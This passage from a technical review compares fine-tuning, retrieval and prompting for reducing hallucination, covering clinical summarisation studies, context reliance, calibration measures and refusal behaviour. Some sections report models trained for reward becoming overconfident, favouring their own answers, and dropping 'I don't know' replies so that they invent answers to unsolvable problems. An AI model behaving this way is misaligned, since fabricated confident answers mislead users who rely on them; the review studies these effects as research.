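| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval led to much higher accuracy than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without paraphrases added at most 6 percentage points and lowered Llama 2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on paraphrases of the facts helped all three models, and accuracy rose with each paraphrase added. This is consistent with Lampinen's later finding that training on several versions of a fact makes it easier for a model to use, although in Berglund's experiments paraphrases did not help models recall facts in reverse order.

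The test suited retrieval particularly well because GPT-4 had written the questions from the same short passages that the search could find, so one passage was usually enough. The models may also have learned more from fine-tuning than their scores reflect, because they were trained on articles but tested on exam-style questions. Retrieval was still ahead on older subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, which the models had already learned a good deal about, but by much less. Mistral's zero-shot score in anatomy was 55.6% unmodified, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval.

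### Advice after surgery

In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions patients might ask after an operation. They fine-tuned it on 450 question-answer pairs written by clinical experts, gave it passages from about 360 pages of patient education material, or did both.

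The test had 150 simulated questions, of which 100 were routine, 20 described emergencies and 30 were unrelated to surgery. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared every answer with a reference answer and scored hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe unsupported content). One clinician scored the same answers separately. Three clinicians judged whether the answers were correct.

| Set-up | Hallucination score, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hallucination score, clinician | Correct answers to the 120 surgical questions | Refusals of the 30 unrelated questions |
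|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.3 | 2.3 | 85.0% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.3 | 1.4 | 90.8% | 30 |
| Retrieval | 1.4 | 1.3 | 91.7% | 27 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 96.7% | 30 |

These are average severity scores, so 2.3 does not mean that the model hallucinated in 2.3% of its answers. All three adapted versions scored significantly better on hallucination than the unmodified model but did not differ significantly from one another. With 150 questions, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

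The comparison with the unmodified model favors the adapted versions. They had instructions to refuse unrelated questions and to follow set wording in emergencies, while the unmodified model received only the question. All 50 emergency and unrelated questions also appeared word for word in the data used to choose the adapted versions' settings. If the judge gave the unmodified model the worst score on all 30 unrelated questions, its average on the other 120 would be only about 1.6.

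Answer length may also have affected the results. The unmodified model's answers averaged 562 words, compared with 105–145 for the others, and a longer answer has more room for statements, including true ones, that are absent from a short reference answer. The adapted versions had another advantage because the reference answers, training pairs and retrieved passages all came from the same source material.

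This study is also weaker evidence about new facts than Ovadia's. The unmodified model already got 85% of the surgical questions right, so fine-tuning probably taught it mostly how long an answer should be and what to leave out. For that purpose, 450 examples worked about as well as a library of documents. Ovadia's models had to learn about events that were not in their training data, and on those fine-tuning did far worse than retrieval.

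### What it costs to supply facts in the prompt

Putting facts in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage what the model has already learned, and a developer can correct a fact by editing a document. But the model has these facts only while they are in the prompt, so they have to be sent with every question, while a fine-tuned model needs only the question. In the postoperative system, every question came with 20 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 41,000 tokens in total. At 1,000 questions a day, that would be up to 41 million tokens of mostly repeated text.

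Retrieving more text does not always improve answers. Prabha and colleagues found that 10 passages sometimes missed relevant instructions, while 30 brought in repeated or conflicting ones. Ovadia and colleagues tried one to five passages and found that no number was reliably best. Mistral's anatomy score ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on the number. Their main results for such subjects use the best-scoring number in each case, which somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval.

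Models also make worse use of the information in long prompts. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the documents were repetitive and partly because results got worse as the prompt grew. Their prompted model still did better than the fine-tuned one on most tests, even though it had less text to work with.

Finally, *FineTuneBench* (2024) notes that models do not reliably stick to retrieved information, especially when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining. This is a problem for anyone who uses retrieval to replace an outdated fact, because the old answer is still in the weights.

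## Summarising and extracting from a given text

When a patient leaves hospital, a language model can draft the doctor's page of plain-language instructions from the notes on the stay. Every fact should come from those notes, so the model doesn't need to have stored anything about the patient, and training on unknown facts matters less than it does for closed-book questions. But fine-tuning can still teach the model to invent things if the training answers contain statements that their sources do not support.

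### More fluent, with twice as many errors

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, write discharge instructions from the "brief hospital course", a section of the notes that doctors write for one another. The researchers first prompted the model without examples, then fine-tuned it on discharge instructions that clinicians had written. Two clinicians, who did not know which version had produced which text, marked every statement that the source contradicted or did not support, then settled their disagreements.

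Fine-tuning Llama raised the number of such statements from 29 to 57. GPT-5, also prompted without examples, made 36. The test set contains 20 patients' notes, so each total probably covers 20 summaries. That would mean about 1.5 errors per summary for the prompted Llama, 2.9 for the fine-tuned one and 1.8 for GPT-5.

The last column below is for a version of Llama that learned from corrected summaries.

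| Type of error | Prompted | Fine-tuned on clinicians' texts | Trained on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Unsupported time, place, number or name | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Other unsupported wording | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Contradiction of the source | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 57 | 15 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the number of contradictions, so the model apparently did not get worse at understanding the notes. However, unsupported statements rose from 21 to 50, particularly those about procedures and medications, where the errors rose from 3 to 19.

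Fine-tuning raised the clinicians' average fluency rating from 4.05 to 4.53 on a five-point scale, but lowered the rating for consistency with the source from 4.08 to 3.03. Readers choosing between the two versions by fluency would have picked the less reliable one. GPT-5 had the highest fluency rating, 4.73, and a consistency rating of 3.55. Its summaries scored higher for relevance than the prompted Llama's, so they may have contained more statements that could be wrong, and the error counts don't adjust for length.

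### What doctors write that the notes do not contain

The clinicians' own texts are the likely cause. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two sixth-year medical students compared 100 doctor-written discharge instructions with the same section of the notes. They marked 286 items, of which only 15 contradicted the source. Most of the rest were probably not mistakes, because a doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, that appears elsewhere in the record, or that changed just before the patient went home.

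Training doesn't show the model where such additions come from. Suppose 40% of the doctors' texts give a dose that is missing from the source. The model can't copy the dose, so it lowers its loss by writing a common dose about 40% of the time. Kang and colleagues found the same kind of guessing in multiple-choice questions.

If imitation is the cause, a fine-tuned model should make unsupported additions about as often as doctors do. The doctors' texts had 2.86 marked items each, and the summaries from Seethakantha's fine-tuned model had 2.85, if there were 20 of them. Different people marked the two sets, so such a close match is partly luck, but Hegselmann's group got a similar figure, 2.60, from Llama 2 70B after fine-tuning it on the 100 original texts.

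To test the explanation directly, they then removed or replaced every marked item in the 100 texts by hand and fine-tuned a second copy of Llama 2 on the cleaned versions. They also gave GPT-4 either original or cleaned texts as demonstrations. Each set-up summarised the same 20 notes, and the students marked the summaries without knowing which model had written them.

| Model and examples | Marked items per summary | Key facts missing | Words |
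|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 100 original texts | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 100 cleaned texts | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original demonstrations | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned demonstrations | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the training texts cut the number of marked items in Llama's summaries by 40%. The summaries were about as long as before and left out about as many key facts, so writing less does not by itself explain the improvement. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1, which together account for most of the difference. Contradictions rose from 3 to 4. In one example, the model trained on the original texts wrote that a patient should increase the diabetes drug metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in the source. The model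 trained on cleaned texts wrote that the same patient should continue the usual medications.

This is good evidence for imitation, though 20 notes are few and the number of errors varied a lot between summaries. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the second model still made 1.55 errors per summary after training on texts without errors. The experiment didn't include an untuned Llama 2, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on clean texts is better than prompting.

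GPT-4's totals under the three prompts were 14, 8 and 9 marked items, too few to rank the prompts. It did about as well with cleaned demonstrations as with none. Five original demonstrations may have done some harm, but any such effect was far smaller than the difference between the two fine-tuned Llamas.

Common automatic scores can hide the problem because they measure how closely a summary matches the doctor's wording. Hegselmann's group fine-tuned LED, an older summarisation model, on tens of thousands of the doctors' texts. LED matched the doctors' wording better than any other model, while GPT-4 did poorly. But when the students rated consistency with the source, GPT-4 did much better than LED.

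### Training on corrections

Each student took about 18 minutes to mark one doctor-written text. Seethakantha and colleagues automated the marking. Llama first wrote a summary, a detector marked the parts that the source did not seem to support, and Llama revised those parts. Detection and revision were repeated until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a fixed limit. The original summaries contained 29 errors. After revision with the better of two detectors they contained 22, and after revision without a detector they contained 31.

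The researchers then used pairs of first drafts and revisions as training data for direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a summary of the note, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in π. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the model being trained becomes twice as likely to write the revision and half as likely to write the draft, the loss drops to 0.41.

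A draft and its revision should share much of their wording, so the loss depends heavily on the corrected passages. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't compare two texts, and it makes every word of the doctor's text more probable, whether or not the source supports it.

After DPO, the model made 15 errors without revision. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8. The preference pairs for DPO came from MedCat, a detector that checks whether the medical concepts in a summary also appear in the source. If the source gives a pacemaker rate of 40 and the summary gives 50, both mention the pacemaker, so such a detector could easily miss the error. This may not fully explain the remaining contradictions, because revision with MedCat but without DPO left only one.

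Only one clinician graded the outputs of two smaller models. DPO halved Llama-3.2-3B's errors from 26 to 13, but reduced Gemma 3 4B's only from 15 to 13. Before any extra training, Gemma made as few errors as the larger Llama did after DPO, so choosing a different model can help as much as training.

### Quoting patients' messages

Fine-tuning has the opposite effect when the training answers consist of words from the source. In *PVminerLLM*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models label patients' messages and survey responses and quote the words that justified each label. For example, if a patient wrote about being unable to afford the bus fare, the label might be economic stability, with those words as evidence.

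The researchers compared fine-tuned models with the same models given two demonstrations. They counted a quotation as a hallucination if it did not appear word for word in the message.

| Model | Invented quotations, two demonstrations | Invented quotations, fine-tuned | Evidence found, two demonstrations | Evidence found, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.16% | 1.32% | 40.4% | 83.0% |
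| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.03% | 1.31% | 36.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.58% | 0.88% | 62.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.87% | 0.73% | 56.4% | 88.7% |

The smallest model improved most, from inventing about one quotation in 10 to one in 76. The fine-tuned models also found much more of the evidence, so they did not improve by quoting less.

In this task, copying from the message always lowers the training loss. The contrast with the doctors' texts fits the imitation explanation, although the two studies differ in much more than their training answers. Two demonstrations did not make the small models copy reliably, while the largest model mostly did so already.

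The word-for-word test is strict, because a model that corrects a patient's spelling fails it. But with two demonstrations, the models also made up whole phrases that had no basis in the message. A model can also quote a message accurately and still assign the wrong label. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated invented quotations, but 13% of the main labels from the 70-billion-parameter model were still wrong, down from 28% with two demonstrations.

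### Symptoms in Spanish hospital records

In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 open models found mentions of psychiatric concepts, such as hopelessness or delusions, in 358 documents from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. Precision (the share of reported mentions that were correct) and recall (the share of real mentions that the model found) are averages over 109 concepts.

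Across all the models, precision was 0.13–0.57 zero-shot, 0.12–0.72 with up to five examples, and 0.81–0.90 after fine-tuning. Four of them show how differently examples can work:

| Model | Precision: zero-shot | Examples | Fine-tuned | Recall: zero-shot | Examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 8B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
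| Llama 3 70B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Small | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

With examples, Aya 8B found nearly every real mention because it labelled almost everything as a mention, and Mistral Nemo's precision fell by almost half. The examples were all phrases that express the concept and included none that merely resemble it, which may have made some models more likely to give a positive label.

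Fine-tuning removed most of the false findings, but nine of the 11 models then missed more real mentions than they had when prompted with examples. Llama 3 70B missed 26% after fine-tuning, compared with 6% when prompted with examples. The prompted model could be the better choice for a researcher who plans to check every finding by hand.

Some of the gain in precision may come from a change in the task. The prompted models answered a separate yes-or-no question about each concept in each document, which gave them more than a hundred chances per document to report something false. The fine-tuned models read a document once and listed the concepts they found, with the words that expressed them.

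The benefits of fine-tuning mostly carried over to a second Colombian hospital. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 0.02 to 0.16, and larger models generally lost less.

The same study has evidence that models also imitate omissions in their training data. Frydman-Gani and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Small on artificial notes so that they could publish the model without exposing patient data. Another model had written the sentences around chosen symptoms, but it often mentioned other, unlabelled symptoms. Fine-tuning on these incomplete labels gave an F1 of 0.49, below the 0.60 that Mistral Small had reached zero-shot, probably because the model learned to leave symptoms out. A program that searches for known phrases then added the missing labels, raising their number from 3,440 to 5,427, and fine-tuning on the fuller set gave an F1 of 0.79.

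### When "hallucination" means an off-task reply

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models on 12 biomedical datasets. When LLaMA 2 13B assigned topics to cancer research papers zero-shot, the researchers found hallucinations in 102 cases (32%). They found none when the prompt included one demonstration or after the model was fine-tuned.

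But Chen and colleagues count a reply as a hallucination if it fails to address the request. In one of their examples, the model asked the user to provide the list of topics, which is useless but contains no false or unsupported statement. The drop from 102 to zero therefore shows that one demonstration can make an older model do the task at all, but it is little evidence of whether the model's answers are true.

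Their results on finding disease names in text bear more directly on reliability. With one demonstration, LLaMA 2 13B found 449 of 960 names, up from 148 zero-shot, but it also reported more wrong ones. Its F1 score rose from 0.22 zero-shot to 0.38 with one demonstration, 0.48 with five and 0.87 after fine-tuning. GPT-4's best score was 0.64, with five demonstrations, so the fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B clearly beat a much stronger model that was only prompted.

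Fine-tuning had no such advantage for summaries. Two healthcare professionals rated summaries of 50 biomedical papers for accuracy on a five-point scale. BART, an older model fine-tuned for the task, scored 4.76, compared with 4.79 for zero-shot GPT-3.5 and 4.83 for zero-shot GPT-4. BART's summaries were more complete, scoring 4.02 compared with about 3.6 for the GPT models. Zero-shot LLaMA 2 scored 3.42 for accuracy, but the professionals did not rate its fine-tuned version, so the study doesn't show how fine-tuning affected its unsupported statements.

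### Summaries outside medicine

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested one family of models on summarisation before and after each kind of training. GPT-4o split every summary into statements and checked each against the source. The table shows the share of statements that the source supported.

| Qwen2.5 model | Prompted | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 72% | 73% | 77% |
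| 1.5B | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3B | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7B | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Supervised fine-tuning slightly reduced unsupported statements here, so the doubling in the discharge study is not a general effect of fine-tuning on summaries. Differences of one or two points could be noise. Model size mattered much more than training.

For DPO, Lakara and colleagues made the worse summary in each pair by corrupting a good one. When they only swapped names and other details for false ones, the smallest model scored 71%, below ordinary fine-tuning. When they also rewrote a small part of the summary to include unsupported information, it scored 77%. Heavier rewriting worked less well, possibly because the model could then tell the two summaries apart by style.

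Training answers are also a problem in news datasets. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, note that human reviewers generally prefer language models' summaries to the reference summaries in well-known datasets. They therefore discarded the references and had four models summarise news stories and chat conversations. GPT-4o then marked the parts of each summary that the source text didn't support. At least one unsupported part appeared in 64–83% of Llama 3.2 1B's summaries, depending on the dataset, and in 17–30% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

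The researchers used the error-free summaries for ordinary fine-tuning and compared this with methods that also train on the marked errors. One of these, unlikelihood training, adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each marked token, where p is the model's probability for that token. This penalty is 2.30 if p is 0.9 and 0.11 if p is 0.1, so the model learns to avoid the marked words without unlearning the rest of the summary. On the conversations, unlikelihood training raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5. GPT-4o also gave these scores, so the model may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences, although a separate automatic measure improved as well. The main results include no untuned model, so they compare fine-tuning methods with each other, not with prompting.

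The largest improvement comes from He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a text from a list of the claims in a source without adding anything to them. They first fine-tuned it on examples whose answers stayed close to the listed claims, then used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). On two tasks, summarising BBC news articles and answering questions from long documents, the average share of supported claims rose from 73.6% to 93.3%.

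The researchers built their preference pairs differently from the others, by deleting some claims from a list and having the fine-tuned model write a new text from the rest. The original text counts as better when the source is the full list, and the new text counts as better when the source is the shortened list. Because the same text can be right for one source and wrong for another, the model can't succeed by learning a style and has to check what the source contains.

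### Reliance on the supplied text

Most chatbots are fine-tuned on general instruction data, where summarising is only one of many tasks. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how this training affects a model's use of supplied text. They altered facts in short biographies and other passages, then asked questions to which the passage and the model's memory gave different answers. Llama 2 7B followed the passage about 30% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% early in fine-tuning, but only about 35% later. The same pattern appeared with two other models and two other instruction datasets. Telling the model to trust the passage did not prevent the decline.

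Scores on standard tests, including one for reading comprehension, kept rising throughout. An ordinary passage usually matches the model's memory, so the comprehension test can't show whether the model used the passage or its memory.

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with two kinds of training example. In one, the text mentions that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, and the model needs the text to answer which instrument she played. In the other, the same text is about Einstein, and the model can also answer from memory. If the model at first gives "violin" a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.5 for Einstein, the losses are 3.0 and 0.7, so examples like Emmy's dominate early training and teach the model to use the text. Once it does, their losses are small, so examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can lower the loss on those further by relying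 on memory.

The decline remained when training examples that overlapped with the test facts were removed, and when only examples that came with a text were kept, which rules out some simpler explanations. Choosing the training data according to the paper's theory helped only partly. The models are old, and the results are more relevant to summarising new reports about a famous person or a company than to summarising a hospital note, because the weights hold no competing facts about the patient.

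*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) also traces the problem to training data. In three common instruction datasets, few answers depended much on user-supplied text. Adding a special marker to the prompts for those few answers during fine-tuning, and using the same marker at inference, improved performance on tasks with a supplied text.

Training a model only on source-based tasks can make it worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), this made Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, more faithful to its sources but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Its replies also became shorter, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell among replies of similar length.

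A newer experiment found that fine-tuning can increase reliance on supplied text. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents. In some runs all eight were about the question's subject, and in others none were. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when they supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents.

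This seems to contradict Goyal's results, but the difference probably comes from the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model needs to store less information in its weights when the training text supplies it. In Goyal's explanation, the model comes to rely less on the text because much of it repeats information already in the weights.

Goyal and colleagues count it as a success when a model follows a passage that contradicts well-known facts, while Uzunoglu and colleagues count it as an error when a model follows a misleading document. A summary should follow its source even if the source is wrong, but a model answering a factual question should not repeat the errors of a bad web page.

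## Confidence and willingness to say "I don't know"

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. If a model names a winner of the Rosenblatt Award and gives its answer a 30% chance of being right, the user knows to check it, and a developer can have the software withhold answers below some confidence threshold. Both uses depend on whether answers given at 30% confidence are right about 30% of the time.

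### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into M bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| ÷ N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The sum runs over all bins. |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. They all fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, or 20 points. If the model gives another 100 answers at 50% confidence and gets 50 right, that bin's accuracy equals its confidence, and the overall ECE drops to 10 points.

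A low ECE doesn't mean a model is accurate or that its confidence is useful. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always reports 70% scores 0.21, while one that reported 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones would score a perfect 0.

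### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how its confidence is measured. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. For a free-text answer, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but then longer answers look less certain. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. They can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true", a method known as P(True).

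Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question many times. If 35 of 50 sampled answers name Michio Sugeno in some wording, the confidence is 70%. This avoids the problem of length, because "Sugeno" and "It was Michio Sugeno" count as the same answer, but it takes 50 times as much computation as asking once.

The third way is to ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "very high". This works with any chatbot. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and it may not match the token probabilities or how often the model repeats its answer.

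### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the right values, as the theory by Kalai and his co-authors also implies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Counting all other answers as one, its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, an easy improvement that pretraining should already have made.

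To make it, though, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first token. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long calculation. So the theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, and makes no such prediction for models that reason first or that developers have trained with rewards.

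Nakkiran and colleagues checked this in more than 650 runs on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They drew 50 answers to each question and put five demonstrations in every prompt. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters, despite their very limited knowledge. When base models reasoned before answering the mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50.

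### What the first few demonstrations do

An older study looked at how calibration changes as demonstrations are added. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, used token probabilities from LLaMA-30B, a base model. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE in points:

| Task | No examples | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 61%, 8 | 93%, 16 | 96%, 11 | 96%, 8 |
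| CB (does one text imply another?) | 50%, 7 | 70%, 31 | 81%, 19 | 80%, 18 |
| OpenBook QA (science questions) | 39%, 4 | 56%, 23 | 65%, 21 | 66%, 19 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 37%, 26 | 83%, 4 | 82%, 5 | 86%, 5 |

In the first three rows, a single example raised both accuracy and calibration error, and further examples reversed some or all of the increase in error. AGNews showed the opposite pattern. The low error without examples doesn't show that the model can do the task, since a model that can't may spread its probability almost evenly across the answers and be right about as often as chance.

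Nakkiran's group did not vary the number of examples, so it is unclear whether newer base models still get worse after the first example. The two groups also seem to disagree about reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that models which wrote an explanation first were often confidently wrong, whereas Nakkiran's base models were underconfident. Much of this difference probably comes from how confidence was measured. Once a model has written an explanation that leads to B, the token B is almost certain to follow, but if it starts again it may write a different explanation that leads to C. That variation shows up in repeated samples but not in token probabilities.

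### Fine-tuning with little data

In another early comparison, *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on seven classification tasks with small training sets. They compared zero-shot prompting, demonstrations, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with demonstrations in the training prompts, and concluded that miscalibration occurs with every method. Fine-tuning helped most on recognizing what a customer wants, a task new to the model, where it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 23 points zero-shot to 1. On five-way film ratings, fine-tuning raised the ECE from 14 to 40.

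Some of these figures can't be right. For two-way classification of film reviews, the paper reports an accuracy of 95% and an ECE of 91 points. With two options, the model's chosen answer has a probability of at least 50%, so at that accuracy the ECE could hardly exceed 53 points. The paper's loss figures for this task also suggest that the model was usually confident and right. The general warning about small training sets is reasonable, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

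### Does instruction tuning make calibration worse?

Two studies from the summer of 2026 compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and reached different conclusions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from 68.1% to 71.8%, and average expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from 6.2 to 19.3. Putting the questions in the tuned models' usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE. The ECE rose in all six pairs.

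*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared eight pairs of models on 500 voice-assistant requests, each belonging under one of 60 labels such as "play music". The tuned version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better calibrated in three. Calibration error fell from 17.3 points to 6.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.0 to 8.5 for Qwen2.5-3B.

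Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, so the choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement. Its ECE rose from 6.6 points to 11.8 on the exam questions, or 16.7 in chat format, but fell from 39.6 to 32.9 on the voice requests. On the exams, confidence was the probability of one letter among four, while on the voice requests it was the combined probability of everything the model wrote, up to 20 tokens. A base model that keeps writing after the label would therefore get a low confidence score even when the label was right. Instruction tuning trains a model to stop, which could lower the ECE without changing how well the model's confidence in the label itself matches its accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues call their measure approximate and warn that it is sensitive to label length.

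The exam study is therefore the better evidence on knowledge, and other work is consistent with it. Zhang's group found Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA 2-Chat more accurate but less calibrated than their base models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama 2's chat version changed its answers more than the base version when someone rephrased the question.

Calibration seems to depend on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had DPO was much worse. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which favors accurate probabilities, while training for reward does not. Suppose one answer to a type of question is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that splits its answers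 60–40 is right on 52% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives the first answer is right on 60%. Training for reward therefore favors the second model, which appears 100% confident because it always gives the same answer, even though it is only 60% accurate.

### Trusting an answer because it is its own

Asking an instruction-tuned model for its confidence directly did not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The ECEs below are averages over the six pairs, in points:

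| How they read confidence | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| P(True) | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

In the bottom three rows, three of every four options were wrong, so a model that assigned 86% confidence to whatever option was presented as its answer would have an ECE of 61 points. The error on answers the model chose itself could be much smaller.

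The researchers then moved the same answer from the model's turn in the conversation to the user's. Average confidence dropped by 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure, and the ECE by 10 to 26. GPT-5.2 was also 8 to 22 points more confident in answers presented as its own. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. The results suggest a simple precaution, which is to paste a model's answer into a new message, as if it came from someone else, and ask how likely it is to be right.

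### How reinforcement learning removes refusals

A model can also warn the user by declining to answer, and training can change how often it does so without changing what it knows. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and all other responses received 0, so the models were never rewarded for saying "I don't know".

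The models were then tested on problems that were unsolvable because information was missing. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unsolvable problems in a test called UMWP before the training and 8% afterwards. This loss of refusals is the "hallucination tax". In one example, a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard no longer specified where the numbers began. The trained model assumed that there were 18 of them and answered 37.

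To restore the refusals, the researchers used another model, o3-mini, to make problems unsolvable by deleting a condition or making it vague. These problems made up 10% of the training set, and only a refusal earned the reward on them. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixed set. SelfAware contains factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located.

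| Model | UMWP refused | SelfAware refused | Average accuracy on five solvable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

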